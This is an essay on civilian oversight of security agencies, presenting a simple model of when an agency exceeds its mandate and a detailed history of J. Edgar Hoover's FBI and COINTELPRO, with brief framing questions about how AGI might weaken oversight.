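# Security agencies beyond civilian control, and what AGI would change

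## What civilian control of a security agency is and how it fails

A security agency is a state body that gathers intelligence or protects internal security, largely in secret. Examples include the FBI and the CIA in the United States and Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence. Governments give these agencies powers that other departments lack, such as tapping telephones and paying informers. Some also carry out covert action, which is secret activity meant to change events or harm a target rather than to collect information. In a democracy, security agencies answer, at least formally, to elected leaders. Civilian control is the ability of those leaders, and of the bodies they set up, to direct an agency, learn what it does and stop it. This control has failed before, for example at the FBI under its long-serving director J. Edgar Hoover, and advanced AI may change how easily it fails again.

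Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions include further requirements, such as the high degree of autonomy in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). People disagree about whether frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have reached AGI by late 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said in September that AGI was here, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, with important gaps in many tasks. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in November mocked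 Elon Musk's larger claim of superintelligence because no machine yet drives like a 17-year-old. A security agency could probably use much of what these models can do before this disagreement is settled, since its analysts and translators do most of their work at a computer.

### The instruments of control

An overseer is anyone with a duty to check an agency, such as a minister, a legislative committee, a court, or an inspector general who audits the agency from inside the government. Between them, overseers appoint and dismiss the agency's head, set its budget, write the laws that bind it, require it to report, and rule in court on some of what it does. Overseers don't control the press, but it also helps them check agencies, because legislators learn much of what they know about secret agencies from newspapers.

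Appointment works if a leader can tell beforehand how a candidate will behave in office, but every candidate has reason to seem more obedient than he is. Dismissal works only if the leader dares to use it. Sanchez (2017), in *Republicans and Democrats Are Both Wrong about Leaks from Intelligence Agencies*, recalls that Hoover's files on prominent Americans gave his nominal overseers good reason to fear him.

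Control of funding ought to be the strongest instrument of civilian control. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008), which draws on interviews with former chairmen of both congressional intelligence committees, calls it Congress's best leverage. But legislators need to know what the money buys to use that leverage. In the arrangement the paper describes, the intelligence committees authorise programmes and know the secrets, while the appropriations committees write the budget and mostly do not know them. Agency officials preferred dealing with the appropriators. The 9/11 Commission wanted to combine the two powers, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

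A law binds an agency only if legislators foresaw the conduct and someone can see the breach, and both conditions are hard to meet with security agencies. Roberts (2009), in *How Security Agencies Control Change*, argues that the FBI and CIA gain autonomy when they perform tasks too urgent, secretive or forceful for any law to anticipate. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, reports that reformers in Congress proposed a 276-page charter for the intelligence agencies, but that Congress in 1980 passed only three pages, with a preamble that seemed to let the president ignore the provisions if they interfered with his constitutional duties. Much of the detailed direction is now in a classified annex to the yearly intelligence bill. War on the Rocks reports that most members of Congress never see the annex, so a small group of legislators and staff does the work.

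Reporting duties work only if intelligence officials are candid and their overseers are curious. Mike DeWine, a former senator, complained that intelligence officials answered questions but that you had to ask the right ones. Few legislators know enough to do that. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, found that only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2011) had ever worked in an intelligence agency, whereas typically a third or more of the armed services committees had military experience. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, estimated that members spent half of their eight-year term on the committee learning the basics. Some overseers would also rather not know. In 1973 Senator John Stennis, one of the Senate's leading overseers, said "No, no, my boy, don't tell me" to cut off the CIA's director, who was trying to give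 him a full account of operations abroad.

Courts need someone to bring them a case, and people who never learn that an agency watched them cannot sue. Congress partly addressed this problem in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to review the executive branch's requests for national security wiretaps, but that court still depends on officials to submit the requests. The press needs sources, and an official who gives it secrets commits a felony and can expect the agency to try to identify him.

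Sanchez concludes that all the formal overseers ultimately depend on the agencies to be candid. That seems slightly too strong, given how much journalists and whistleblowers have revealed against the agencies' wishes, but it looks right for routine oversight.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers can look for violations themselves or rely on others to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls the first approach a police patrol and the second a fire alarm. In a police patrol, according to the definition Johnson quotes, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and fix violations and to discourage new ones through this scrutiny. In a fire alarm system, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of ignoring Congress's goals,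 and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

Fire alarms take legislators little effort because other people do the watching, and legislators like them because the member who fixes a grievance gets the credit. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress relied on them most. Later data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach showed more patrolling than they had thought, at least in domestic policy.

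Relying on affected people and organised groups to complain works tolerably for most of government. A farmer whose subsidy fails to arrive notices, knows whom to blame, and belongs to an association that will protest, but someone whose telephone an agency taps doesn't know about it. Few organised groups watch intelligence, either. Of the 25,189 American interest groups in a 2008 directory, Zegart found 1,101 that dealt with foreign policy, and intelligence draws less support than foreign policy as a whole. Graham told Grossman and Simon that intelligence is a "black box" without the journalists, lobbies and academics who watch nearly everything else Washington does. He compared it with the scandal at Walter Reed, the army hospital, where newspaper reporters rather than the responsible departments raised the alarm.

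So only insiders can raise the alarm. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had been monitoring international calls and emails without warrants. Congress then investigated in earnest. Grossman and Simon find the episode sobering because Congress's own classification rules had kept it from stirring up public anger itself, so it had to rely on whistleblowers to interest the press.

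If alarms are rare, oversight depends more on patrols, but legislators have little electoral incentive to carry them out because closed hearings win no votes. By Zegart's count, the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, open and secret together, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart acknowledges that these figures don't measure quality, and that some of the best oversight leaves no trace because officials drop a plan when they picture themselves explaining it to a committee. Intelligence officers call this "the threat of the green felt table". Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State*, which looks at federal agencies generally, also concludes that congressional oversight significantly affects how they behave. But the threat only deters officials who think the committee might find out, and officials in a secret agency have less reason to think so.

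### Autonomy and capture

Weak oversight allows two opposite failures. Agency autonomy is an agency's ability to act on its own preferences against, or without, the decisions of elected leaders. Political capture occurs when a leader uses the agency for personal or party ends and other checks cannot stop it. Sanchez calls the first the Hoover problem and the second the Richard Nixon problem. As evidence for the second, he cites a Senate finding that Nixon authorised wiretaps which gave the White House purely political or personal information unrelated to national security.

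Partisans tend to notice whichever danger is most visible under the current president. Three questions help classify a case regardless of one's opinion of the people involved.

| | Control works | Agency autonomy | Political capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Elected leaders, within the law | The agency | A leader, for personal or party ends |
| Who knew? | Leaders and the other overseers | The agency, and perhaps a few leaders who did not ask further | The leader and part of the agency |
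| Who could have stopped it? | Leaders, legislators, courts | In practice nobody, or only people who did not know | The leader, who did not want to |

The first column includes bad decisions. If elected leaders order something foolish, the law allows it, and the committees hear of it and let it pass, civilian control has worked. The second column covers more than lawbreaking. After September 2001, the FBI resisted becoming a counterterrorism agency to the degree politicians requested, which Roberts treats as a clear case of autonomy. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Roberts cites, goes further and counts an agency as autonomous when politicians find it in their own interest to defer to it, a description that would fit Stennis.

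Some cases do not fit neatly into one column. In the 1980s Congress restricted covert action against the Marxist government of Nicaragua. Staff of President Reagan's National Security Council then built a secret, privately financed organisation outside the regular intelligence agencies to continue the action, and denied its existence to the leaders of both intelligence committees. A Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the affair in 1986. The decision came from White House staff, so this was not an agency defying the president's people. It served a policy more than anybody's personal ends, so it was not quite capture either. The three questions still show where control failed: the committees had the legal power to stop the operation but did not know it existed.

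Leaks are also hard to judge because the same leak can be a check on one failure of civilian control and a symptom of the other. In 2017, officials told reporters about conversations between the incoming national security adviser, Michael Flynn, and the Russian ambassador. They may have been warning the public about a danger. Sanchez thinks they may have had good reasons, but also worries about a country in which politicians who antagonise spy agencies find their phone calls in the news.

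The remedies for autonomy and capture also conflict. The power to replace an agency's leadership at will gives a president a strong remedy against autonomy, but it also makes the agency easy for the president to capture. Anyone who proposes tighter control therefore has to specify who would exercise it.

### When it pays an agency to exceed its mandate

Political scientists often describe delegation with principal-agent theory, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who usually knows more about the work. In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) applied the theory to civilian leaders and their soldiers. He argues that military obedience is never automatic and depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

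*Agency Theory*, an essay on how far the book's argument applies to Africa, describes that argument in detail. Feaver calls obedience "working" and disobedience "shirking", which here doesn't mean laziness. A general who puts great effort into a policy his government has rejected is shirking, and so is one who exaggerates the cost of a mission he dislikes. Officers want particular policies, honour, and freedom from civilian interference. Of these, only the desire for honour usually favours obedience.

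Civilians choose how closely to monitor a security agency. They can select the right people and promise them a light touch in return for good behaviour, rely on outsiders to raise alarms, send in auditors, or, at the most intrusive, take back the authority they delegated. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises the argument that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it tends to be. Monitoring a secret agency is even more burdensome because every inspector needs a clearance.

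In earlier models, leaders punish any disobedience they discover. Feaver's main addition is that they may do nothing, because the culprit is popular or the fight would do them too much harm. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two cases of plain insubordination, by Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War and by Colin Powell over Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Clinton left Powell in his post.

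All this is about armies, and it needs some adjusting. An intelligence service does not usually have tanks to send to the parliament, but far fewer third parties watch it. The basic calculation carries over. In simplified form (Feaver's own version is a game with moves on both sides), an agency exceeds its mandate when

**gain − cost > chance of discovery × penalty**

The gain is whatever the agency wants from the forbidden act. The cost is the money, staff and effort the act takes. Patrols, alarms and the press raise the chance of discovery. The penalty consists of dismissals, budget cuts and prosecutions. Since punishment is uncertain, the penalty should already be an average, so a sanction worth 80 that leaders impose half the time counts as 40.

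An invented agency wants to open the mail of a protest movement. It values the result at 10 and the resources the operation would use at 4, so the net gain is 10 − 4 = 6. The chance that an overseer finds out is 0.2, and the penalty is 40, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8. This is more than the net gain, so the agency does not open the mail.

The agency complies only by a small margin. With everything else unchanged, it would open the mail if the chance of discovery fell below 0.15, the penalty fell below 30, or the cost of the operation fell below 2. The units are arbitrary and nobody can measure these quantities in a real agency, but the direction of each one's effect is clear enough. The following sections change one number at a time.

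The inequality is incomplete. Officers who sincerely believe that the country is in danger may not calculate at all, or may value the gain so highly that no realistic penalty outweighs it. Feaver treats honour mostly as a restraint on disobedience, but a sense of mission can also lead officers to disobey.

The model also assumes a single principal, which Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, list among the theory's standard assumptions, but no American security agency has one. The president and the two intelligence committees share oversight with the committees for foreign affairs, the armed services, appropriations, the judiciary and homeland security, which also have jurisdiction over intelligence. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* blame this overlap for the intelligence committees'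 weakness, while defenders reply that it lets more people scrutinize secret work. With several principals, one may reward what another would punish, as happened over Nicaragua, so the model can no longer treat the penalty as a single number.

Feaver thinks his theory holds only where the armed forces accept that civilians have the right to punish them. *Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that the two sides still bargain wherever the civilian government is more than a front for the soldiers. In the terms used here, if punishing the service could bring on a coup, the penalty is small or falls on the person who imposes it.

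Leaders delegate work to an agency, and with AI the agency delegates part of that work to a machine. Wuttke and colleagues, writing about tax offices, welfare and bail decisions, expect delegation to AI to be hard to assess, reverse and contest, and secrecy is unlikely to make any of that easier. Some writers argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger the racing country's own democracy, but an agency could escape oversight with AI far short of superintelligence. In the example, the mail stays unopened because of a margin of two points. Which of the example's numbers would AGI change, and in which direction?

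## How J. Edgar Hoover made the FBI hard to control

J. Edgar Hoover took charge of the Bureau of Investigation in 1924, when he was 29, and ran it until he died in May 1972. The bureau became the FBI in 1935. Hoover had no fixed term and no legal protection against dismissal, so any of the eight presidents he served under, four from each party, could have fired him at any time.

Hoover mostly changed the penalty in the inequality above. The law allowed leaders to punish the Bureau, but he made them unlikely to do it. Suppose the leaders who oversee the invented agency come to dread a fight with its director, so the agency expects an average penalty of 20 instead of 40. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × 20 = 4, less than the net gain of 6, so the agency opens the mail. The real FBI opened at least 130,000 first-class letters in eight cities between 1940 and 1966, according to *Intelligence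 Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a report by the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies after Hoover's death.

### Stone's rule and Roosevelt's orders

Between 1917 and 1924 the federal government investigated war protesters, labour organisers and supposed revolutionaries, often with help from a private vigilante group. It arrested thousands of people in the Palmer raids of 1920, which Hoover, then a young lawyer at the Justice Department, helped to organise. Harlan Fiske Stone, who became attorney general in 1924, responded by restricting the Bureau to investigating conduct that federal law prohibited, not people's opinions. Stone also warned that a secret police "may become a menace to free government and free institutions", because people do not always notice its abuses quickly. He then appointed Hoover to run the Bureau, and Hoover accepted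 the limits.

Stone's rule was good because an outsider could tell when the Bureau broke it, by checking whether a statute forbade the conduct under investigation. But it was weak because it was only an attorney general's instruction. Congress never put it into law, and the Church Committee notes that it lasted little more than a decade.

The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) trace the FBI's intelligence structure to the executive branch in 1936, not to Congress. President Roosevelt gave Hoover a vague order to investigate "subversive activities", and the president and his attorney general explicitly allowed investigations of conduct that no statute covered. No presidential directive from Roosevelt to Kennedy defined "subversive". Robert Jackson, one of Roosevelt's attorneys general, pointed out in 1940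 that the law defines murder and larceny but has no definite standard for subversion, and that people in office tend to find it in anyone who wants to replace them.

This was formally civilian control, since an elected president had given the order, but in practice Hoover decided what the order meant. The historian Athan Theoharis titled a 1976 article on the subject *The FBI's Stretching of Presidential Directives*. The Bureau investigated the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections. According to a report from the first year, the organisation tended to "steer clear of Communist activities", and the Church Committee found that nothing in the following decades rebutted this.

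Later attorneys general gave the Bureau more discretion. In 1954 the Supreme Court denounced local police in California for hiding a microphone in a defendant's bedroom. That May the attorney general told Hoover that he didn't think the decision applied to national security cases. In those cases, he said, the Bureau could keep installing microphones, subject only to its own "intelligent restraint".

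### Reputation, Congress and the agents

Hoover's first protection was public admiration. In the 1930s, newspapers, radio and films made heroes of the "G-men" who hunted bank robbers, and his staff kept them supplied with stories. The Bureau earned some of this admiration. Hoover opposed the internment of 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and in 1966 the Supreme Court praised the Bureau's "exemplary" record of telling suspects their rights.

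The FBI also worked to manage its reputation. SuperSummary's study guide to Beverly Gage's biography *G-Man* describes Hoover preparing a publicity blitz about the Bureau's wartime successes as soon as the war ended. The Church Committee found that the FBI was on close terms with the chairman of a national magazine, and through him "squelched" an unfavourable article about the Bureau, delayed another, and stopped the magazine from publishing one by Martin Luther King.

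All this affected the people who were supposed to check the FBI. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the Church Committee, said at a 1975 hearing that members of his own family had told him for years what the Bureau was doing to dissenters, and that he had assured them the FBI wouldn't do such things. In the terms of police patrols and fire alarms, his family had raised the alarm, but he trusted the Bureau too much to believe them. *How Security Agencies Control Change* quotes Daniel Carpenter as saying that autonomous agencies can use their political legitimacy to influence the laws that empower them. Hoover's FBI hardly needed to, because Congress never passed a law that set out what its domestic intelligence work was for or when an investigation could begin.

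Congress also made little use of its power over the FBI's budget. According to the Church Committee, Congress seldom asked what its appropriations paid for. John Rooney, the longtime chairman of the House subcommittee that handled the Bureau's budget, boasted that he had never cut it. Congress made no substantial inquiry into the FBI's intelligence policies until 1975, almost forty years after Roosevelt's order. Some members pressed the agencies for more domestic intelligence, so intimidation and inattention do not fully explain Congress's inaction.

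FBI agents did not have the job protections of the ordinary civil service, so Hoover could hire, promote, transfer and dismiss them largely as he liked. This power helped him turn a corrupt office into a professional one, but it also made disagreeing with him risky. William Sullivan ran the intelligence division for ten years, and Hoover forced him out in 1971 after they quarreled.

Two episodes from the 1960s show the effect on the Bureau's judgement. In August 1963 the intelligence division described Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement as an "obvious failure". Hoover disliked this conclusion. The Bureau then changed its position without any significant change in the facts, and he was soon telling Congress that Communist influence on the movement was "vitally important". The following year the New York office concluded that one of Martin Luther King's advisers was not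 a Communist sympathiser. Headquarters replied that there was no substantial evidence that he was *anti*-Communist either, and told the office to keep investigating him.

Hoover's hold over personnel probably harmed oversight most by keeping insiders silent, because those who could have reported misconduct risked losing their livelihoods. It therefore lowered the chance that misconduct would be discovered, as well as the penalty if it was.

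### What the files did

FBI headquarters built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, which staff could search through a general index of names. Hoover kept some of the most sensitive papers separately in his own office, including a set labelled "Official and Confidential". An official who searched only the central files could miss these papers, and Hoover could decide who saw them. After he died, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed another set of them. She told a House subcommittee in 1975 that this set held only personal correspondence, and nobody can now check whether that was true.

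The evidence for the common claim that Hoover stayed in office by blackmail is uneven. The FBI certainly used secretly gathered material to hurt people. Most notoriously, it mailed King a recording from microphones in his hotel rooms, with a note that he took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. But King was a private citizen who could not dismiss Hoover, and there is much less proof that Hoover threatened politicians who had that power.

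In the best-known case involving a president, it is unclear whether Hoover meant to threaten him or only to warn him. In February 1962 Hoover informed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and a White House aide that a woman who had been telephoning the White House was also in touch with a Chicago gangster. The next month he had lunch alone with President Kennedy. Senate investigators later found that the last call between the woman and the White House came a few hours after that lunch, but they found no record of what the two men said. An FBI director should warn a president about such a friendship, but whatever Hoover intended, Kennedy would also have learned from the warning that Hoover knew about it.

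Evidence that members of Congress feared Hoover is easier to find than evidence that he threatened them. *America's Unchecked Security State* (2025) quotes a letter in which Harry Truman told his wife that "all Congressmen and Senators are afraid of" Hoover, and added that he himself was not. The letter is good evidence of what Truman believed about his colleagues, but it doesn't show that Hoover had threatened any of them or had damaging files on most of them.

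Fear may have protected Hoover all the same. A senator who suspected that the FBI knew about his affair had reason to leave its budget alone, even if Hoover never threatened him and had no file on the affair. Historians who look for written threats will therefore underestimate the files' influence, though nobody knows by how much. The files probably deterred some critics, but many politicians supported Hoover because they liked what he did.

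### Political information for presidents

A simpler reason presidents kept Hoover is that he was useful to them. The Church Committee found that every administration from Roosevelt's to Nixon's permitted, and sometimes encouraged, government agencies to handle essentially political intelligence. Its examples include both requests from the White House and information the FBI volunteered.

| President | What the FBI did or supplied | Part played by the president or his administration |
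|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt | Put on file the names of citizens whose telegrams opposed his defence policy and supported Charles Lindbergh | Asked for it |
| Truman | Inside information on a former Roosevelt aide's attempts to influence appointments, on unions' negotiating plans and on journalists' publishing plans | Received it |
| Eisenhower | Reports on purely political and social contacts with foreign officials by Eleanor Roosevelt, the financier Bernard Baruch and Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas | Received it |
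| Kennedy | Wiretaps on a congressional staff member, three executive officials, a lobbyist and a law firm | Had the FBI do it |
| Johnson | Checks of its files on his critics and on the staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater; reports from electronic surveillance at the 1964 Democratic Convention | Asked for the checks and received the reports |
| Nixon | Wiretaps that produced purely political or personal information, some of it about a Supreme Court justice | Authorised them |

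Hoover sent many of these reports in letters directly to White House aides, although his immediate superior was the attorney general. Truman and Eisenhower may not have asked for the items in the table. If they did not, Hoover was showing them what the Bureau could do for a president.

Much of this was political capture, and under Hoover capture and autonomy reinforced each other. A president who had asked the Bureau for political information was in a weaker position to object to its other work. He had also given Hoover a secret to keep, and he stood to lose the Bureau's help if the two fell out.

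Of the presidents Hoover served under, Lyndon Johnson perhaps made the most political use of the FBI. He had it compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party line. Its reports on the anti-war movement emphasized Communist influence, a view Johnson had already expressed, and played down the fact that Communists did not control the vast majority of demonstrators. In 1964, Johnson exempted Hoover from compulsory retirement at 70. Nobody has shown that he did this in exchange for the FBI's help, and Hoover was popular enough that Johnson might have done it anyway.

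### Was he a rogue director?

The Church Committee found that intelligence agencies' excesses often came in response to pressure from the officials whom the agencies had a duty to inform. It also found some support for the common account of Hoover as a rogue who deceived the elected leaders above him. Agencies occasionally started improper activities and hid them from those officials. Attorneys general were supposed to approve warrantless wiretaps in writing beforehand, but in many cases the FBI ignored this requirement or got approval only afterwards.

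Gage's *G-Man* (2022) challenges the rogue account by stressing how much support Hoover had from both parties and the public. If she is right, presidents kept him largely for the ordinary democratic reason that voters and Congress liked him. That would mean his autonomy depended on keeping their support, and he seems to have understood this. In 1966, as courts and senators grew less tolerant of secret surveillance, he ended the FBI's own mail opening and restricted its break-ins, although the Bureau kept accepting copies of letters the CIA had opened. In 1970 he objected to the Huston plan, a White House scheme for more illegal surveillance at home.

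However, the FBI's popularity doesn't show that the public consented to what it did. Most Americans who admired the FBI knew it as films portrayed it. They had not heard of COINTELPRO, its secret programme for disrupting domestic political groups, so they could hardly have approved of it. Gage's point is stronger for politicians, many of whom knew more than the public and still wanted Hoover to stay.

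*No Gestapo* (Blain, 2021) challenges the picture of an all-powerful Hoover in a different way, by studying his failed bid to expand the FBI's foreign intelligence work. In 1940 Roosevelt put the FBI in charge of foreign intelligence in the Western Hemisphere, and the Bureau set up a Special Intelligence Service to work in Latin America. Hoover was reluctant at first and tried three times to hand the service to someone else, according to an article by G. Gregg Webb quoted in ClearanceJobs (2014). By the end of the war he had changed his mind and was proposing that the FBI run a "World-Wide Intelligence Service".

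Hoover's prospects looked decent, since an investigation under Roosevelt had favoured the FBI as better organised and less prone to abuses, and Hoover worked to win over Truman. Truman did disband the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime foreign intelligence agency, in 1945. But in January 1946 he created a Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, and Hoover had to give up even Latin America, as *Truman on CIA* recounts. Blain calls this an "abject defeat" and gives three connected causes: Truman's own resistance, the number of rival agencies that had come out of the war, and decision makers' deep aversion to an "American gestapo". Blain also questions how far war empowers security officials, since Hoover lost so badly just after the largest war in history.

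Hoover's failed bid for a foreign intelligence role shows that he could not expand into a new field without a president's approval. He needed Truman's signature, and rivals who wanted the same territory had good reason to tell Truman what was wrong with the idea. His domestic work could continue as long as nobody interfered, because Roosevelt's order already covered it and no other agency was competing to watch American dissenters on the same scale. Although Truman blocked him abroad, he left him in charge of the FBI and went on receiving his political reports. But the foreign intelligence dispute was a single contest, at a time when a new president was redesigning the whole intelligence system, so it doesn't show how Hoover would have fared against Johnson or Nixon.

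### The ten-year limit and the argument over independence

In 1968, while Hoover was still director, Congress required the Senate to confirm future directors. In 1976, after his death, it limited each director to a single ten-year term. The limit makes it much harder for a director to accumulate loyal subordinates, favours and secrets as Hoover did over nearly half a century. Ten years is also longer than any president can normally serve, which was meant to loosen the tie between a director and the president who appoints him.

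The ten-year term is a maximum, and a president can dismiss a director at any time. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 after an ethics inquiry. Congress can also waive the limit. In 2011 it passed a special law that let Robert Mueller, the only director since Hoover to have completed ten years, stay for two more.

In May 2017 Donald Trump fired James Comey, four years into Comey's term, while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Comey's replacement, Christopher Wray, promised the Senate "to lead an independent Bureau". In late 2024, with more than two years of Wray's term left, Trump announced that he would nominate Kash Patel, a political ally, to replace him. Wray resigned before the inauguration, and the Senate confirmed Patel in February 2025 by 51 votes to 49.

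Patel had told senators that no one would lose their job over the cases they had worked on. In August 2025 the FBI dismissed Brian Driscoll, who had been its acting director before Patel arrived. Driscoll and two other former officials then sued, alleging that Patel had told Driscoll that Patel's own job depended on removing agents who had investigated Trump. If the allegation is true, the FBI was being captured through the same power over careers that Hoover had used for himself.

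In *FBI Independence as a Threat to Civil Liberties*, Walker (2018) argues that the FBI should be less independent of the president, although many people concluded the opposite from Comey's dismissal. If the FBI does not answer to the president, who answers to the voters, it answers to nobody. Walker says that for most of its history the FBI has had the same main purpose as the army, to protect the country against foreign enemies, and that the founders insisted on civilian control of the army because they feared what it might do to people's liberties. In his view, soldiers escape that control when they disobey orders, act without enough monitoring, or exert too much influence over policy, and the FBI has done all three. He blames its independence for much of the mass arrests, wiretapping and harassment of civil rights leaders.

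Hoover's career supports a good part of this argument, but the argument depends on voters finding out about abuses. They could not punish Johnson for checks on Goldwater's staff that they had never heard of. Several of the abuses in the table above also happened because the FBI did what the president or his people wanted, and more presidential control would not have prevented those. Someone also has to be able to investigate a president, and a director who expects to be fired for doing so may not try.

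Walker's answer to that last point is that Congress should greatly expand its own capacity to investigate the executive branch. If people still want independent criminal investigations, he would split the FBI into an independent agency that investigates crimes and another, answerable to the president, that handles national security. Britain similarly separates its police from MI5, its domestic security service.

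The split makes sense for criminal cases, because a prosecutor has to prove them in open court, where a judge can check the agency's work. National security investigations seldom reach court. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of suspected subversives, and the government prosecuted none of them for planning or advocating its overthrow. Under Walker's plan, the agency that answers to the president would do this kind of work, and Congress would be the main outside check on it.

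## COINTELPRO and how it stayed hidden

The FBI could rarely prosecute the people it investigated as subversives, so in August 1956 it began COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a formal programme to disrupt their organisations in secret. Counterintelligence normally means work against foreign spies. The Bureau took its methods from that work, but most of the targets were Americans engaged in politics at home. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study of more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents, therefore calls the programme covert action. Over fifteen years, agents proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370, about three a week.

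### The five programmes

More than half of the approved actions were against the Communist Party. FBI witnesses said they resorted to these actions because the Supreme Court had made the Smith Act, a law against advocating the government's overthrow, useless for prosecuting party members. The dates don't quite fit, because the Smith Act rulings came in 1957, after the programme had started. Field offices had also been taking similar actions on their own initiative before 1956.

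In 1961 the Bureau added the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist group, to its COINTELPRO targets. The Bureau had no evidence that the party spied or organised violence, and one of its complaints was that the party ran candidates for public office. The supervisor who started this programme apparently thought it only fair to treat both Marxist parties alike. Headquarters approved just 45 actions and closed the programme in 1969.

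Three more programmes followed. "White Hate" began in 1964 and targeted the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" began in 1967, and "New Left" began in 1968. These labels were imprecise. The Black nationalist programme covered the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), Martin Luther King's nonviolent organisation, and the supervisor of the New Left programme could define his target only as "more or less an attitude".

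FBI headquarters told field offices to "expose, disrupt, misdirect, discredit, or otherwise neutralize" Black nationalist groups. Bureau witnesses said COINTELPRO was meant to protect national security and prevent violence. Neither purpose explains why the FBI targeted two students for defending the use of a four-letter word at a demonstration. The Bureau itself didn't think the New Left had inspired the demonstration. The Church Committee concluded that the FBI also saw itself as the guardian of the existing social order, and cases like this one are hard to explain otherwise.

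The strongest case for COINTELPRO is its operation against the Klan. Klansmen were involved in murdering civil rights workers, and local police often would not help. The FBI had good informants inside the Klan and mostly kept to the groups it had named at the start. The head of the COINTELPRO unit conceded that the Bureau might have managed without these techniques, but doubted it could have done the job as well or as quickly. He may be right, but the evidence is mostly the Bureau's opinion of its own work. Across all five programmes, field offices reported results for only 22 percent of approved actions, even though headquarters had told them to claim credit when in doubt.

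Just over a quarter of the actions aimed to turn members or groups against each other, and about as many spread propaganda. Some were silly, such as mailing a Reader's Digest article to college administrators, but others could have killed someone. The Bureau wrote anonymously to the leader of a violent Chicago gang, the Blackstone Rangers, that the Black Panthers had "a hit out" for him, hoping to provoke reprisals against the Panthers' leaders. It also spread false rumours that particular Panthers were police informers, although it believed the party had murdered two suspected informers. Field offices listed at least four assaults among their results.

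### A letter from St. Louis

In January 1970 the FBI's St. Louis field office wrote to headquarters about a woman who was an officer in two local groups. One was a branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which opposed the Vietnam War. The other, ACTION, was a biracial civil rights group that practised civil disobedience. Two informants had told the office that her husband was asking suspicious questions about her and the Black men in ACTION. The informants did not know whether his suspicions were justified. The office proposed sending him an anonymous letter to confirm them, and hoped that a "marital tempest" would deprive both groups of a valuable leader.

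A proposal of this kind went to the headquarters agent who supervised the programme, then up through his superiors. It normally needed approval from at least an assistant director, and often one of the top three men in the Bureau decided. Reviewers did consider the harm an action might do. The New Left supervisor testified that before recommending a letter to a spouse, he would ask what the Bureau would gain if the couple split up and whether it was "worth it". In February 1971 headquarters refused to let an office label an imprisoned Panther an informer because he might die as a result, but it approved two similar proposals the next month. The main concern in every review was whether the action might embarrass the Bureau.

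Headquarters let the St. Louis letter go ahead, and the husband received it. In June the office reported as a "tangible result" that the couple had separated after a series of arguments. It said the letter was probably not the only cause, but claimed it had "contributed very strongly". Agents who reported good results often got a letter of commendation or an incentive award. When Senate staff later asked the woman whether ACTION had ever been violent, she could think only of someone once spitting in a communion cup and members sometimes swearing.

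The approval procedure did not include legal review. George Moore, who ran the section responsible for the Klan and Black nationalist programmes, said of their constitutionality that "we never gave it a thought". The assistant director in charge of the Bureau's Inspection Division testified that his job was to determine whether agents were pursuing the programme effectively, not whether it was proper.

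Four months before the St. Louis proposal, Hoover wrote to Attorney General John Mitchell about the "maximum possible neutralization" of the Klan. Mitchell could have asked what neutralization involved and who else it was being used against, but there is no record of a reply. The House subcommittee that handled the FBI's budget was unlikely to hear of the letter. Hoover's last briefing paper for the subcommittee to mention COINTELPRO dates from 1966, before the New Left and Black nationalist programmes existed.

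### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI's campaign against King began as an investigation of his friends. According to Stanford's King Institute, Hoover warned Attorney General Robert Kennedy in February 1962 that King's close adviser Stanley Levison was secretly a Communist. That October the Bureau opened its main investigation of King and the SCLC. Hoover had already seen a memo reporting that nobody had investigated King, and had written "Why not?" on it, according to APM Reports' *King's FBI File*.

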